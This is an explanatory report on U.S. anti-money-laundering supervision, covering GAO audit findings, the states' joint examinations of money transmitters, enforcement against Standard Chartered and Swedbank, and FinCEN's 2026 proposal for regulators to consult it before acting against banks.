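GAO found that 28 of the 43 agencies had not sent the IRS the information on MSBs, and only four had sent schedules. The agencies that did send data used different formats, which made the data harder for the IRS to use. The IRS did not share its schedules with the states, but gave them an annual plan with the number of firms it would examine and not their names. IRS officials argued that a quarterly schedule would be of little use, because field managers received new cases as often as every week and could choose when to visit. A list of likely visits would still have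 been more useful than the number of firms alone.

Better information sharing could also have partly made up for the IRS's limited powers. One state regulator pointed out that after a joint examination, the state could take enforcement action under its own law, which the IRS could not do. The IRS and two states tested joint examinations in the summer of 2008, but differences in licensing rules, staffing and confidentiality made them hard to organize.

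Merging the federal examiners would not have solved this problem, because the states would still license and examine many of the same firms. Signing agreements that neither side could enforce did not help much either.

### Who could search the reports

The IRS could see all BSA reports in 2009 because it stored them. Other examiners had less access, and some had none.

Federal bank regulators could search suspicious activity reports (SARs) filed by banks and credit unions, but not those filed by other kinds of firm. A bank's regulator therefore could not see a SAR that a money transmitter had filed about one of the bank's customers. The regulators could also download only a limited number of records at a time. Under a separate arrangement, FinCEN sent the OCC a compact disc each month with the SARs filed by the banks the OCC supervised. SEC staff had direct access and reviewed 100 to 150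 SARs a day from securities and futures firms.

FINRA conducted more than 2,000 BSA examinations of brokers in fiscal 2008 but had no direct access to reports. It had to request them from FinCEN or the SEC and often waited a long time. It mainly asked FinCEN when it suspected that a firm had not filed all the SARs it claimed. FINRA officials said they had started work on an access agreement in 2002 but had last discussed it with FinCEN in March 2006. Some state agencies also lacked access.

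Examiners use these reports to decide which firms to visit and what to check. For example, a broker that handles large foreign transfers but files almost no SARs might deserve an early visit. An examiner without access to the reports might not notice the problem until the visit had begun.

FinCEN was cautious about FINRA because FINRA is a private body. A SAR contains unproven suspicions about named people, so FinCEN had good reason to set conditions on access. That does not justify a delay of many years, particularly when FINRA was already responsible for checking whether brokers filed SARs properly. A unified supervisor could have given its examiners access as part of their jobs, although it would still have needed to control who searched the database and why.

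IRS officials also asked FinCEN for studies of money laundering on the southwest border, like those it gave to law enforcement, so that they could decide where to send their staff. FinCEN replied that it had to concentrate on products that would help several agencies. It used similar analysis to direct IRS examiners in the border operation it announced in December 2025.

### Meetings without the main futures examiner

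In 2009 the agencies had no regular private meeting where all of them could discuss examinations. FinCEN ran an advisory group that met twice a year, but financial firms also attended, so examiners could not talk freely about their methods or findings. Bank regulators had their own working group, which did not normally include the SEC, the CFTC or the IRS.

GAO recommended that the agencies consider holding regular private meetings, and that the SEC and the CFTC consider including the self-regulatory organizations that conducted their examinations. In April 2009, the bank regulators began inviting the SEC, the CFTC and the IRS to their working group once a quarter. The SEC asked for FINRA to be allowed to attend too.

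The CFTC refused to include its self-regulatory organizations in the meetings and gave GAO two reasons. It was unsure whether the meetings came under the federal law on advisory committees, which might restrict the attendance of private bodies. It also knew of no way under the BSA to make these organizations keep SARs confidential, and participants had discussed details of specific SARs at earlier meetings.

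The refusal mattered because it kept out the National Futures Association, which conducted 268 of the 281 BSA examinations of futures firms in 2007. The CFTC could pass on the association's findings, but it had less direct experience of examining firms. The legal doubt about attendance may not have been decisive, since the SEC wanted FINRA, also a private body, to attend. The concern about SARs was more serious, but the agencies could have discussed specific reports in a separate session.

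The table shows what happened to each of GAO's 2009 recommendations.

| Recommendation | What followed | GAO's final status |
|---|---|---|
| IRS should coordinate MSB examination schedules with the states | IRS completed guidance on joint examinations by May 2011 | Implemented |
| FinCEN and the other agencies should consider regular private meetings | Quarterly meetings began in April 2009 | Implemented |
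| SEC should consider including its self-regulatory organizations | SEC asked for FINRA to attend | Implemented |
| CFTC should consider including its self-regulatory organizations | CFTC declined | Not implemented |
| FinCEN should agree on a referral process with IRS | They adopted a plan in May 2010 | Implemented |
| FinCEN should complete agreements on access to BSA reports | FinCEN signed eight new and 12 expanded agreements with states; FINRA's was still unfinished in September 2013 | Implemented |

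"Implemented" did not always mean the problem was solved. Guidance on joint examinations does not ensure that the IRS and the states exchange schedules. FinCEN also decided, on the CFTC's advice, not to give the National Futures Association direct access to the reports.

GAO raised that decision again in 2019 and recommended that FinCEN explore direct access for the association. It also found that FinCEN had left the association out of its advisory group for five years, until March 2018. FinCEN disagreed with the recommendation but told CFTC staff what an application should contain. The association applied in December 2020, almost twelve years after the 2009 audit.

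### What confidentiality protects

Two kinds of secrecy limit what agencies can share. The BSA restricts the disclosure of SARs. A suspect who learned about a report could move the money, destroy evidence or threaten the employee who filed it. Secrecy also protects innocent customers, since a SAR records a suspicion that nobody may ever prove.

Bank regulators also keep examination findings confidential, and can claim a legal privilege against disclosing them in a lawsuit. Confidentiality is meant to encourage banks to be open with examiners. It also reduces the risk that a leaked criticism will frighten depositors before the bank can correct the problem.

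The 2004 agreement let FinCEN use examination findings while preserving these protections. The regulator still owned the information it shared. FinCEN could use it in investigations and, after notifying the regulator, rely on it in a penalty order, but needed the regulator's written approval for other public uses. If someone demanded the information through a court, FinCEN had to tell the regulator before complying and raise any privilege the regulator asked it to claim.

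Findings from joint examinations were harder to share because they belonged to both a federal agency and a state, so the federal agency needed the state's approval before sending them to FinCEN. The 2005 template for state agreements included a paragraph in which the state consented in advance, which solved the problem only for states that signed.

These rules help explain why FinCEN hesitated to give private bodies direct access to SARs, and why state findings could be slow to reach it. They do not explain why the IRS waited so long for decisions on its referrals, since the IRS was already allowed to send FinCEN the files. Merging the federal agencies would remove the need for some of these permissions, but the combined agency would still have to protect SARs and examination findings when dealing with states, courts and private bodies.

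### What happened to the reports

Investigators who use BSA reports also need to tell FinCEN which ones helped. If FinCEN knew which SARs had led to arrests, it could tell banks what to look for and help examiners concentrate on the controls that produce useful reports. Without that feedback, examiners can check whether a bank filed its reports properly but have little evidence of whether the reports were useful.

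In 2019, GAO found that FinCEN and some law enforcement agencies had measures of how useful the reports were but did not share them regularly. FinCEN had begun giving individual firms feedback in 2017, but few received it. GAO recommended that FinCEN consider more regular feedback and publish summary figures more consistently.

Congress responded with a law, passed at the start of 2021, that required the Department of Justice to give the Treasury Secretary annual statistics on how agencies used BSA reports, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions. GAO found in August 2022 that none of the agencies Justice contacted had provided the required figures for its first report. Most did not record the connection between a BSA report and the outcome of a case. Two agencies tracked some uses, but Justice left out their data because it had no procedure for following up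 on its requests.

The gap extended beyond BSA reports. In 2024, GAO found that the government had no comprehensive data on the results of its money-laundering investigations, because each agency kept its own records. FinCEN's surveys of law enforcement agencies helped little, because only 2 to 10 percent of those asked between 2018 and 2022 responded. GAO recommended that FinCEN improve the surveys and report fully on its progress in carrying out the AML Act, and that the Justice Department lead an effort to produce government-wide data on outcomes.

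All three recommendations remain open. FinCEN told GAO in January 2026 that it had redesigned its 2025 surveys and had asked its contractor to check whether the agencies that responded differed from those that did not. It had also updated its web page on the AML Act, but still had no formal plan for regular progress reports.

The work on outcomes had a larger setback. Justice had been relying on the Organized Crime Drug Enforcement Task Forces, which brought several agencies together on major cases, to build a shared database. The program had started to match the agencies' records and test ways of combining them, but it stopped operating in July 2025. In September the Attorney General approved a plan that divided some of its functions and resources among the FBI, another part of Justice and the Department of Homeland Security.

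Putting one agency in charge of examining firms would not have produced these figures, because investigators and prosecutors would still have had to record which BSA reports they used and what happened in each case.

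## Several supervisors over one firm

GAO (2009) reported that a state agency examined some money services businesses and learned afterwards that the IRS had recently visited them. GAO advised the IRS and the states to coordinate their schedules. This is an example of overlap, in which two or more agencies have authority over the same conduct of the same firm. The opposite problem is a coverage gap, in which there is too little supervision.

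A supervisory system can have both overlaps and gaps. A money transmitter that operates nationwide answers to more than forty states and the IRS for its anti-money-laundering controls, while a small transmitter with one license may wait years for a federal examiner. The law professor Jacob Gersen called these conditions overlapping and "underlapping" jurisdiction in *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006). Removing an overlap helps close a gap only if the examiners it frees are sent to firms that are going unexamined.

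### How often states examined the same transmitter

States began licensing money transmitters more than a century ago to protect customers whose money was in transit. In the 1990s several states added BSA compliance to their examinations, and the practice became very common after September 11, 2001. In testimony to a House committee, Levine (2012) complained that members of a money transmitters' trade group faced "multiple duplicative and uncoordinated onsite state examinations".

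The complaint came from the industry, but state regulators accepted much of it. Their national association, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), conceded in *Reengineering Nonbank Supervision* (2019) that transmitters often had more examinations than banks or other non-bank firms. Every state except Montana had a law covering these businesses, and no two were identical. The problem grew as firms expanded. In 2015, 37 transmitters operated in 40 or more states, and by early 2019, 71 did.

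States had been trying to work together since 2009, when their regulators signed an agreement to share information and conduct joint examinations. In a joint examination, one team from several states examines a firm, in place of a separate team from each. The table shows CSBS's figures for transmitters licensed in more than one state.

| Year | Multistate transmitters | Transmitters examined | Joint examinations |
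|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 243 | 153 | 56 |
| 2017 | 251 | 164 | 65 |
| 2018 | 253 | 160 | 85 |

In 2018 the states conducted 292 examinations of these 160 firms, or 1.8 per firm, so about 45 percent were repeat visits to a firm that a state had already examined that year. The largest firms probably had more. But even if all 132 repeat visits had gone to the firms operating in 40 or more states, those firms would have averaged only about three examinations each.

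That is far fewer than the "dozens of individual state exams" that Reuters described when the states announced their reform. Forty agencies could examine a firm with forty licenses, and some firms may have had many more examinations than average in a year. But by 2018 many states were already joining other states' examinations, and they accepted another state's work in place of their own 68 times. The figures leave out visits from the IRS and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency that examines how larger remittance companies treat their customers.

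Large financial groups had a similar complaint about federal supervisors. A group that owns a bank, a broker and a futures firm often runs one AML program for all three, so several agencies may review the same policies. An industry representative told GAO that one regulator had approved a procedure and another had asked for changes to its wording. Such overlap takes up staff time and gives the firm conflicting responses, and it doesn't necessarily make it harder to launder money there.

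### One company, one exam

In 2019 the states tested whether a single joint examination could satisfy all of them, in a pilot that included Western Union. The states then adopted the approach for all nationwide transmitters from 2021, as CSBS's *State Regulators Roll Out One Company, One Exam for Nationwide Payments Firms* announced. It initially covered 78 payment and cryptocurrency companies that operated in at least 40 states and together moved more than $1 trillion a year.

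One state leads each examination, with examiners from around the country who include specialists in cybersecurity and money laundering. The other states can send people to take part, accept the results, or accept them and add a few requirements of their own. Each state still issues its own license and can punish the firm.

Repeat examinations of these companies have fallen from more than 40 percent of all examinations to 5 percent, according to CSBS's *Annual Report 2025*. At 40 percent, a firm has about 167 examinations for every 100 that are not repeats. At 5 percent, it has about 105, more than a third fewer. The states conducted 85 of these coordinated examinations in 2025. CSBS's *Enabling State Coordination* reports 58 completed or scheduled, apparently for 2023.

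The 2025 total equals the number of joint examinations in 2018, but the 2018 count covered all multistate transmitters, including those in only a few states. The main change is that fewer states now go back to a nationwide firm after the joint team leaves. CSBS represents the regulators who run the program, and its figures measure only duplication, not whether joint teams find more failures than separate teams did or how many hours a firm spends on one large examination compared with two smaller ones.

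The program also leaves out many firms. About 260 transmitters had licenses in more than one state in 2019, and roughly 190 of them operated in fewer than 40 states. States can still conduct ordinary joint examinations of these firms, but they have made no general promise to accept a single examination.

Differences in state law limit what a joint examination can do, since an examiner from Ohio cannot easily test a firm against a rule that exists only in Texas. A model law, the Money Transmission Modernization Act, gives states common requirements for a transmitter's capital, insurance bond and reserves. By the end of 2025, 27 states had enacted it. CSBS says that transmitters licensed in at least one of those states handle 99 percent of reported money transmission. That figure overstates how uniform the law is, because it includes firms licensed in every state, which must still follow separate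 rules in the states that have not adopted the act.

The IRS is not part of the arrangement. In 2019 CSBS described the states' coordination with the IRS as less developed than their coordination with the CFPB. The states and the CFPB aligned their schedules and visited some companies together. A 2014 law allows Treasury to rely on state examinations, which could remove the remaining federal duplication. The Congressional Research Service's *Telegraphs, Steamships, and Virtual Currency* credits that law with giving transmitters some relief.

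### The case for a second supervisor

Overlap has defenders, including the political scientist Martin Landau, who objected to treating all duplication in government as waste in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). An airliner carries backup systems because any one system may fail, and Landau thought public bodies needed backups for the same reason. He saw federalism and the separation of powers as examples.

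Gersen also argued that if Congress gives two agencies authority over the same subject, each may work harder for fear that the other will act first, and Congress can compare their results. But each may also do less and leave the expense to the other. Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi, in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), accepted that shared authority can waste effort and blur responsibility. In many cases they still preferred making agencies coordinate through agreements, consultation and joint rules to merging them, because a merger can remove the benefits of overlap along with the problems.

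For anti-money-laundering supervision, the defence depends on three claims, and they are not equally strong.

A second supervisor may catch what the first missed. Examiners work from samples, and two examiners may choose different transactions or doubt different explanations. But a single agency can also get a second look by sending a fresh team or reviewing its examiners' files, as the OCC did in its 2005 internal review.

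A second supervisor may also know things about the industry that a laundering specialist does not. When a shop takes cash for a transfer, the money goes into the shop's bank account, then to the transmitter's account, and then to the agent who pays the recipient. A state examiner who follows this chain to check that customers' money is safe may notice deposits that are too large for the shop's business. State departments that supervise both banks and transmitters can also see how each affects the other. CSBS (2016) described banks closing the accounts of money services businesses as a group instead of judging the risk of each one. An IRS examiner would see only the transmitter that had lost its account, and an OCC examiner would see only the bank that had closed it. A single agency could employ people with all of this knowledge, but it might struggle to maintain specialist skills in every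 industry.

The remaining claim is that a second supervisor can act when another will not, which does require separate agencies. If the head of a single supervisor decides to wait, its staff cannot issue an order themselves, however many of them reviewed the file. A supervisor may hold back because it is cautious, short of lawyers or reluctant to expose its own earlier mistakes, and an agency with a different leader may have none of those reasons.

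### Standard Chartered in 2012

The New York State Department of Financial Services was less than a year old when its superintendent, Benjamin Lawsky, accused Standard Chartered, a London bank with a New York branch, of grave violations. The department had reviewed more than 30,000 pages of documents. *In the Matter Of Standard Chartered Bank*, dated August 6, 2012, alleged that the bank had hidden about 60,000 transactions involving Iran, worth some $250 billion, over almost a decade. The bank could lose its New York license, which gave it direct access to the dollar payment system.

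This was mainly a sanctions case, but it is also evidence about the same arrangement, because the bank's state and federal supervisors reviewed its sanctions and anti-money-laundering controls together.

Standard Chartered (2012) rejected the accusations the same day. It said it was already talking with several US agencies, including the Justice Department, Treasury's sanctions office and the New York department itself, about a review of its past compliance. It also said that only $14 million of the transactions had broken US rules, as reported in Mondaq's *Standard Chartered Bank accused of prohibited dealings with Iran*. The two figures are so far apart partly because they measure different things. Until 2008, US rules allowed some Iranian payments to pass through American banks on their way between foreign ones, and the bank maintained that nearly all of its payments qualified. New York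 objected to the concealment, which had kept supervisors from checking whether the payments qualified.

The department and the bank settled within eight days. *Statement from Benjamin M. Lawsky, Superintendent of Financial Services* (Lawsky, 2012) announced a $340 million penalty and a monitor who would report to the department for at least two years. The bank agreed that the conduct at issue involved at least $250 billion of transactions, but not that all of them were illegal. When it completed the New York terms in September, the bank said it could not predict the outcome of its talks with the other agencies (Standard Chartered, *Terms of our settlement with the DFS have been finalised*, 2012).

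On December 10, the Federal Reserve ordered the bank to improve its sanctions and anti-money-laundering programs and fined it $100 million, while federal and Manhattan prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution. The Federal Reserve (2012) explained that a significant part of the fine concerned information the bank had given to the Federal Reserve's own examiners. That supports New York's complaint about concealment, even if the $14 million figure was right.

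New York clearly acted first and obtained a larger penalty than the Federal Reserve did. It is much less clear that New York caught something the others had missed, since the bank was already talking to the federal agencies. Without New York, those agencies might have reached the same settlements in December, or they might have taken longer and asked for less. Moving early also had a drawback, because a bank in talks with several agencies cannot be sure what a settlement is worth if one of them may act alone and threaten the bank's license. New York also kept the penalty it collected, which gave it a reason to move before the others.

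The follow-up is better evidence for a second supervisor. In August 2014 the bank agreed to pay another $300 million because it had not fixed problems as the 2012 settlement required. It also had to stop clearing dollar payments for high-risk business clients of its Hong Kong subsidiary, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *NYDFS Announces Standard Chartered Bank to Suspend Dollar Clearing for High-Risk Clients* (2014). The Federal Reserve's order had been in force for 20 months by then, but New York had its own monitor and did not have to wait for the Federal Reserve to decide that progress was too slow. However, the bank's controls had remained faulty under both supervisors throughout those months.

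### Swedbank in 2026

New York acted alone against another foreign bank on July 16, 2026, when Sweden's Swedbank and its New York branch agreed to pay $50 million. The investigation began after journalists published the Panama Papers, files from the law firm Mossack Fonseca, in 2016. The department then sent Swedbank two requests for information about its dealings with the firm and related parties.

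Swedbank failed to report some of those relationships and withheld information about its subsidiaries in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, according to ICIJ's *Swedbank fined 50 million by New York authorities over Panama Papers revelations*. The bank also failed to acknowledge that European regulators were making inquiries. ICIJ is a network of investigative journalists that led the publication of the leak.

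Two federal agencies had already dropped their own cases. The SEC closed an investigation into the bank's disclosures in September 2025. The Justice Department had been investigating the bank's anti-money-laundering work since 2019 and closed that inquiry without enforcement in January 2026, according to Willkie's *Swedbank reveals that DOJ ended its AML investigation without enforcement* (2026).

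New York penalized the bank for its lack of candor with its regulator, not for the underlying laundering failures, as Morrison Foerster pointed out. Because New York punished different conduct, this is a weaker example of one agency acting when others would not than it first appears, even though it initially looks stronger than Standard Chartered. The Justice Department may have been right that it had no case to bring, and New York may also have been right that the bank had misled it. A duty to answer a supervisor honestly is also easier to enforce than a duty to stop launderers, because the supervisor can compare the bank's answers with what it later learns.

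The order came a decade after the leak. Swedbank's chief executive, Jens Henriksson, said the investigation concerned "conduct from almost a decade ago" (Swedbank, 2026). The case shows that a second supervisor can persist, but it is little evidence that having one protects the financial system in time. The case may still make other banks more careful about what they tell supervisors.

### When two supervisors are better than one

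At HSBC, the OCC supervised the American bank and the Federal Reserve supervised its American parent company. A 2012 Senate investigation found that OCC examiners had reported dozens of problems with the bank's anti-money-laundering controls over several years before the agency took formal action in 2010. The OCC and FinCEN fined TD Bank in 2013 for not reporting suspicious transactions, but in 2024 the bank pleaded guilty over failures that lasted from 2014 to 2023.

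These cases count against the idea that giving more agencies authority over a bank improves supervision. But no bank in these cases had full examinations from several separate supervisors. FinCEN relied largely on the OCC's examiners, so it was likely to miss any failure that those examiners missed or that the OCC judged too mildly.

Suppose two supervisors examine the same firms and each misses 30 percent of the serious failures. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss the same failure only 9 percent of the time, because 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the second supervisor simply accepts the first one's report, the two still miss 30 percent. The table shows some cases in between.

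| How the supervisors work | Calculation | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|
| One supervisor | 0.3 | 30% |
| Two, working independently | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% |
| Two, but one accepts the other's report half the time | 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.09 | 19.5% |
| Two, but one always accepts the other's report | 0.3 | 30% |
| Two independent supervisors who each relax and miss 60% | 0.6 × 0.6 | 36% |
| Three, working independently | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 | 2.7% |

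Two supervisors can do worse than one if each takes less care because the other is also watching. With these numbers, two do worse once each misses more than about 55 percent. Some state banking departments did something similar in the early 2000s when they left the Bank Secrecy Act to federal examiners.

In practice, supervisors of the same firm are never fully independent of one another. They question the same managers and read documents that the firm has chosen to give them, so a firm that deceives one may deceive them all. The leaked files mattered in the Swedbank case because they did not come from the bank. Supervisors who share methods are also more likely to make the same mistakes. If the joint examination manual of 2005 left out a warning sign, examiners at all five agencies were more likely to overlook it.

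Adding a second supervisor also increases false alarms. If each of two independent supervisors wrongly faults 5 percent of sound firms, nearly 10 percent of them will get at least one unjustified finding.

The same arithmetic applies to the states' joint examinations. When other states accept one team's results, they give up their own independent examinations of the firm. To do as well as two separate teams in the example, the joint team would have to miss no more than 9 percent of failures. It may come close, since it can recruit specialists whom a small state could not afford, but CSBS has published no figures to show this. Each additional independent examination also adds less than the one before. In the example, a second catches another 21 percent of failures, a third about 6 percent and a fourth about 2 percent. A fortieth would find almost nothing new, though the firm would still have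 to pay for it.

An agency can also set conditions for relying on another's work. Some futures industry examiners told GAO that they might shorten their own review if FINRA had examined the same firm in the past six months without major findings. The firm also had to use the same compliance officer and procedures for its securities and futures businesses. These conditions limit how far one mistake can spread, although they do not make the examiners independent of FINRA.

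Supervisors that examine a firm jointly can still decide independently what to do about a failure. After a joint examination, forty states have one set of findings, but each can still use its own license as leverage. New York used that kind of power against Standard Chartered while federal agencies were still negotiating. This leverage works only if someone has found the failure and the firm cannot escape the stricter supervisor by switching licenses.

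## FinCEN's 2026 proposal to direct bank supervision

In April 2026 FinCEN proposed that federal regulators notify it and consider its views before taking significant action over a bank's AML program. The proposal would also raise the threshold for such action, which may matter more to banks.

The proposal partly carries out the AML Act, which became law at the start of 2021. The act requires Treasury and the federal functional regulators to consider several points when they set standards for AML programs and examine firms: firms spend private money on work that also benefits the public, people without bank accounts need financial services, effective programs protect national security, and firms should give more attention to higher-risk customers than to lower-risk ones. The act also requires Treasury to publish national priorities and examiners to check whether firms have taken them into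 account. FinCEN published the first priorities in June 2021. None of these provisions requires a regulator to consult FinCEN before acting against a bank. FinCEN bases the proposed consultation requirement on its general authority to administer the BSA.

### Coordination, consultation and control

Agencies coordinate when they exchange information and try to act consistently, but each still decides alone. Under the 2004 agreement between FinCEN and the bank regulators, for example, a regulator can cite a bank first and tell FinCEN within 30 days. Consultation is more demanding because an agency must ask for another's view and consider it before deciding, though it may reject that view. An agency has control if it can order another to act or stop it from acting.

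The proposal would change FinCEN's role in bank supervision from coordination to consultation. FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the change as affirming the bureau's "central role" in supervision, but the change falls well short of giving FinCEN control. On paper, FinCEN's director can already direct agencies that use delegated authority, and the proposal would not expand that power.

### How the consultation would work

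The new duty, in proposed section 1020.221 of FinCEN's regulations, would apply to the OCC, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the NCUA. "Bank" in that section includes credit unions.

A regulator would first decide whether it was about to take a "significant supervisory action", meaning a letter or other formal decision in which it identifies an alleged fault in the bank's BSA compliance, tells the bank what to do about it, and calls for significant or program-wide measures. A letter telling a bank to replace its transaction monitoring system would count, but one asking it to file two late reports probably would not. An examiner's suggestions and informal comments would never count. The definition is somewhat circular, because an action is significant if it calls for significant measures. FinCEN asked the public whether the definition was clear enough and whether starting from "any written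 communication" made it too broad.

The regulator would then send FinCEN's director written notice at least 30 days before acting. It would have to enclose the relevant parts of the draft report or order, the examiners' supporting working papers, and the relevant information the bank had submitted. It could leave out anything the bank might claim is legally privileged. If the director asked for more, the regulator would have to respond as far as reasonably practicable.

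The director could then comment on the planned action, including on whether the bank's program was effective overall, but FinCEN would not have to comment. The regulator would have to consider any comments, but would not have to reply in writing or explain why it disagreed.

A regulator could, in its "sole discretion", give less notice if it needed to act sooner against an unsafe or unsound practice. Serious AML failures can be unsafe practices, so a regulator that wanted to act quickly would often have grounds to.

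The main improvement on the 2004 agreement is timing. FinCEN would learn of a planned action 30 days before the bank did, instead of up to 30 days after, and could comment while the regulator could still change its mind.

When reviewing a case, the director would weigh the considerations in the AML Act and how far the bank had advanced the national priorities, for example by giving investigators highly useful information, analyzing data on its own initiative or making effective use of artificial intelligence. The director would also consider the bank's size and risk profile, so that a small bank with low-risk customers would not be at a disadvantage for having little to report.

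FinCEN is better placed than a bank's regulator to judge whether the bank's reports are useful, because it holds the reports and deals with investigators. An OCC examiner might see a bank with poor paperwork, while FinCEN might know that its reports had helped break up a fraud ring. However, GAO found that most law enforcement agencies did not track which reports had helped them. Without those records, FinCEN's director might rely on a few memorable successes or on the bank's own account. Large banks, which can afford teams of analysts to work with investigators, would probably find it easier to earn this credit.

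### A higher threshold for action

The proposal distinguishes establishing an AML program from maintaining it. A bank establishes a program by designing suitable controls, arranging training and independent testing, and appointing a compliance officer in the United States. It maintains the program by carrying it out "in all material respects".

Under the proposal, once a bank had properly established its program, FinCEN and the regulators could take enforcement action or significant supervisory action over the program only for a "significant or systemic" failure to carry it out. If the bank had not properly established its program, they could act as they do now. Suppose a bank's policy requires staff to review each alert within 30 days. If one branch reviewed a dozen alerts late, the failure would be isolated, but if the bank cut its review team and left thousands of alerts unread for a year,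 the failure would be systemic.

Many cases would fall between these two, and the wording leaves room for argument. FinCEN describes a significant or systemic failure as one that arises from failing to implement the program "in all material respects". The more natural reading is that a bank must carry out every material part, so one serious lapse could be enough. A bank's lawyers might argue instead that the bank must have failed in every material respect. FinCEN asked whether the phrase needed clarification.

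Banks would also have a reason to describe every fault as a mistake in carrying out a good design. FinCEN tried to limit this by treating updates as part of the design. If a bank's own testing shows that a new type of customer is high risk, but the bank keeps treating those customers as low risk, it has failed to establish an adequate program and the higher threshold does not protect it. FinCEN also said it did not intend to allow "paper programs" that meet the requirements only in appearance.

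The protection covers only actions based on the program requirement. FinCEN could apparently still fine a bank for failing to file suspicious activity reports, since a separate rule requires those, and prosecutors could still bring criminal charges.

The bank regulators already took this approach to cease-and-desist orders in their 2020 statement. The proposal would extend it to supervisory letters, which regulators send far more readily than orders. It would also turn guidance into a regulation, giving a bank firmer grounds for objecting to a regulator's demands. FinCEN asked whether calling a binding provision a "policy" was confusing.

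### What FinCEN still could not do

FinCEN would have no veto. If the OCC wanted a bank to review five years of wire transfers and FinCEN thought one year was enough, the OCC could wait 30 days, consider the objection and still demand five years. FinCEN could still decline to impose its own penalty.

The proposed rule's duty to consult FinCEN would also apply only when a regulator used the examination authority that FinCEN had delegated to it. The duty would not cover regulators' orders and fines, which they issue under banking law. A regulator could try to avoid consulting FinCEN about a letter by basing it on banking law too.

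Most regulated firms would be outside the arrangement, because the four regulators supervise only 8,623 banks and credit unions, about 2 percent of the firms that must have an AML program. The IRS would not have to consult FinCEN before sending a violation letter, and the higher threshold would not protect most of the firms the IRS examines. A money transmitter would have to establish and maintain a program under much the same wording as a bank, but the government would not promise to overlook isolated faults. The 365 banks without a federal regulator would be protected from FinCEN penalties for minor failures because they are banks, but their examiner, the IRS, would not have to notify FinCEN.

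FinCEN asked whether it should extend these provisions to other firms. For the IRS, consultation would do little about the lack of penalties after its examinations, and advance notice might add another delay.

State regulators would not have to consult FinCEN either, so New York could still act against a bank under its own law without warning. At a state bank that the FDIC and the state examine together, the state could make its own demands while the FDIC waited for FinCEN's view.

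Another part of the proposal would strengthen FinCEN's position less obviously. A bank with a federal regulator can now largely satisfy FinCEN's program rule by following its regulator's rule. FinCEN would remove that provision and expect banks to follow FinCEN's rule directly. This would make little difference while the rules matched. But if a regulator later changed its rule and FinCEN did not, the regulator's banks would have to satisfy both, and FinCEN's interpretation would carry more weight than it does now.

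### The regulators' own proposals

Three of the four regulators have proposed rules that would close much of the gap in legal authority. OCC, FDIC and NCUA's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026) would require the agencies to consult FinCEN before taking any enforcement action or significant supervisory action over BSA compliance, including action under banking law. The duty would cover cease-and-desist orders, money penalties and informal agreements with a bank. The notice period and the exception for urgent cases are the same as in FinCEN's proposal.

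The OCC could then no longer rely on its own statute to avoid consultation. However, the duty would be in the regulators' own rules, so each could later propose to repeal it.

The three agencies would also apply the "significant or systemic" threshold to their own actions. This is hard to reconcile with the banking statute that requires an order when a bank fails to correct a problem its regulator has already reported, and a regulation cannot override a statute. The conflict may be small in practice, because since 2007 the regulators have generally read the requirement as covering only serious problems.

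Regulators normally forbid banks to disclose their confidential findings, but the OCC (2026) announced that the proposal would let banks share any information with FinCEN about certain supervisory and enforcement actions. The agencies drafted one version that would let a bank write to FinCEN's director alone and another that would require it to send its regulator the same material at the same time. The OCC, FDIC and NCUA thought that copying the regulator might better protect legal privilege but could discourage banks from coming forward. Copying the regulator seems the better choice, because the regulator could then correct a one-sided account.

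The number of cases could be a problem for FinCEN. At the 2005 rate of 2,119 enforcement actions a year, it would receive more than eight notices each working day, not counting supervisory letters. That figure is old and includes many minor credit union cases, but FinCEN has only about 270 staff for all its work. FinCEN expects the whole rule to cost it $6.2 million in the first year and about $7.5 million a year after that, or 3 to 4 percent of its 2025 budget. If Congress does not provide the money, FinCEN will have to cut other work. If its staff cannot review the files in time, the consultation will add a month's delay with little benefit.

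FinCEN and the three agencies asked whether to limit the consultation duty to cases involving banks with at least $10 billion in assets, or to require consultation only when a bank requests it. A size limit would save a lot of work, but FinCEN would see few of the small banks whose treatment it might want to compare. Consultation on request would work more like an appeal, since a bank would ask for it mainly when it expected FinCEN to be more lenient than its regulator.

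The Federal Reserve did not join the April proposals, although FinCEN listed it among the agencies it had consulted. The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal on July 7, which PYMNTS's *Fed Joins Banking Regulators to Overhaul Financial Crime-Fighting Rules* (2026) presented as catching up with the other regulators. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed proposal calls for higher threshold for BSA/AML citation* that the Federal Reserve would emphasize systemic flaws over isolated shortcomings. According to Morrison Foerster, it would also require banks to include FinCEN's priorities in their risk assessments, as the other regulators would.

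It is less clear whether the Federal Reserve would commit to consulting FinCEN on actions under its own authority. FinCEN apparently expected this, since the April draft lists the Federal Reserve's program rules among those under which the director would review a planned action. FinCEN's rule would require the Federal Reserve to give notice when it used delegated authority. But without a matching duty in its own rules, the Federal Reserve could use its own authority to issue an order or impose a fine without the 30 days' consultation that would be required of the OCC. Whether FinCEN reviewed a bank's case before the regulator acted would then depend partly on the bank's charter.

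### One finding under both processes

Suppose OCC examiners discover that a national bank's monitoring system has missed every wire transfer from a new foreign-business unit for eight months. The OCC plans to send a letter on April 1 telling the bank to fix the system and review the missed transfers. The table compares the current process with the one FinCEN and the OCC have proposed.

| Stage | Present process | Proposed process |
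|---|---|---|
| Judging the fault | OCC decides how serious it is | OCC also decides whether the fault is in the program's design or in how the bank carried it out |
| Before the letter | OCC has no duty to consult FinCEN | OCC sends FinCEN notice, the draft and supporting papers by March 2 |
| Bank's own account | Confidentiality rules limit what the bank can tell FinCEN | Bank may send FinCEN information about the planned letter |
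| The letter | OCC sends it on April 1 and notifies FinCEN by May 1 | OCC considers any comments from FinCEN, then sends, changes or drops the letter |
| A later order | OCC tells FinCEN before announcing it | OCC gives FinCEN another 30 days' notice |
| FinCEN penalty over the program | FinCEN may impose one | FinCEN may impose one only for a design failure or a significant or systemic failure |

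The cause of the fault would matter more than it does now. If the bank never assessed the new unit's risks, its program was badly designed and the OCC could act as before. If the bank's policy covered the unit but a technician forgot to connect it to the system, the OCC would have to show a significant or systemic failure. Eight months of unmonitored foreign transfers would probably qualify, but three days probably would not.

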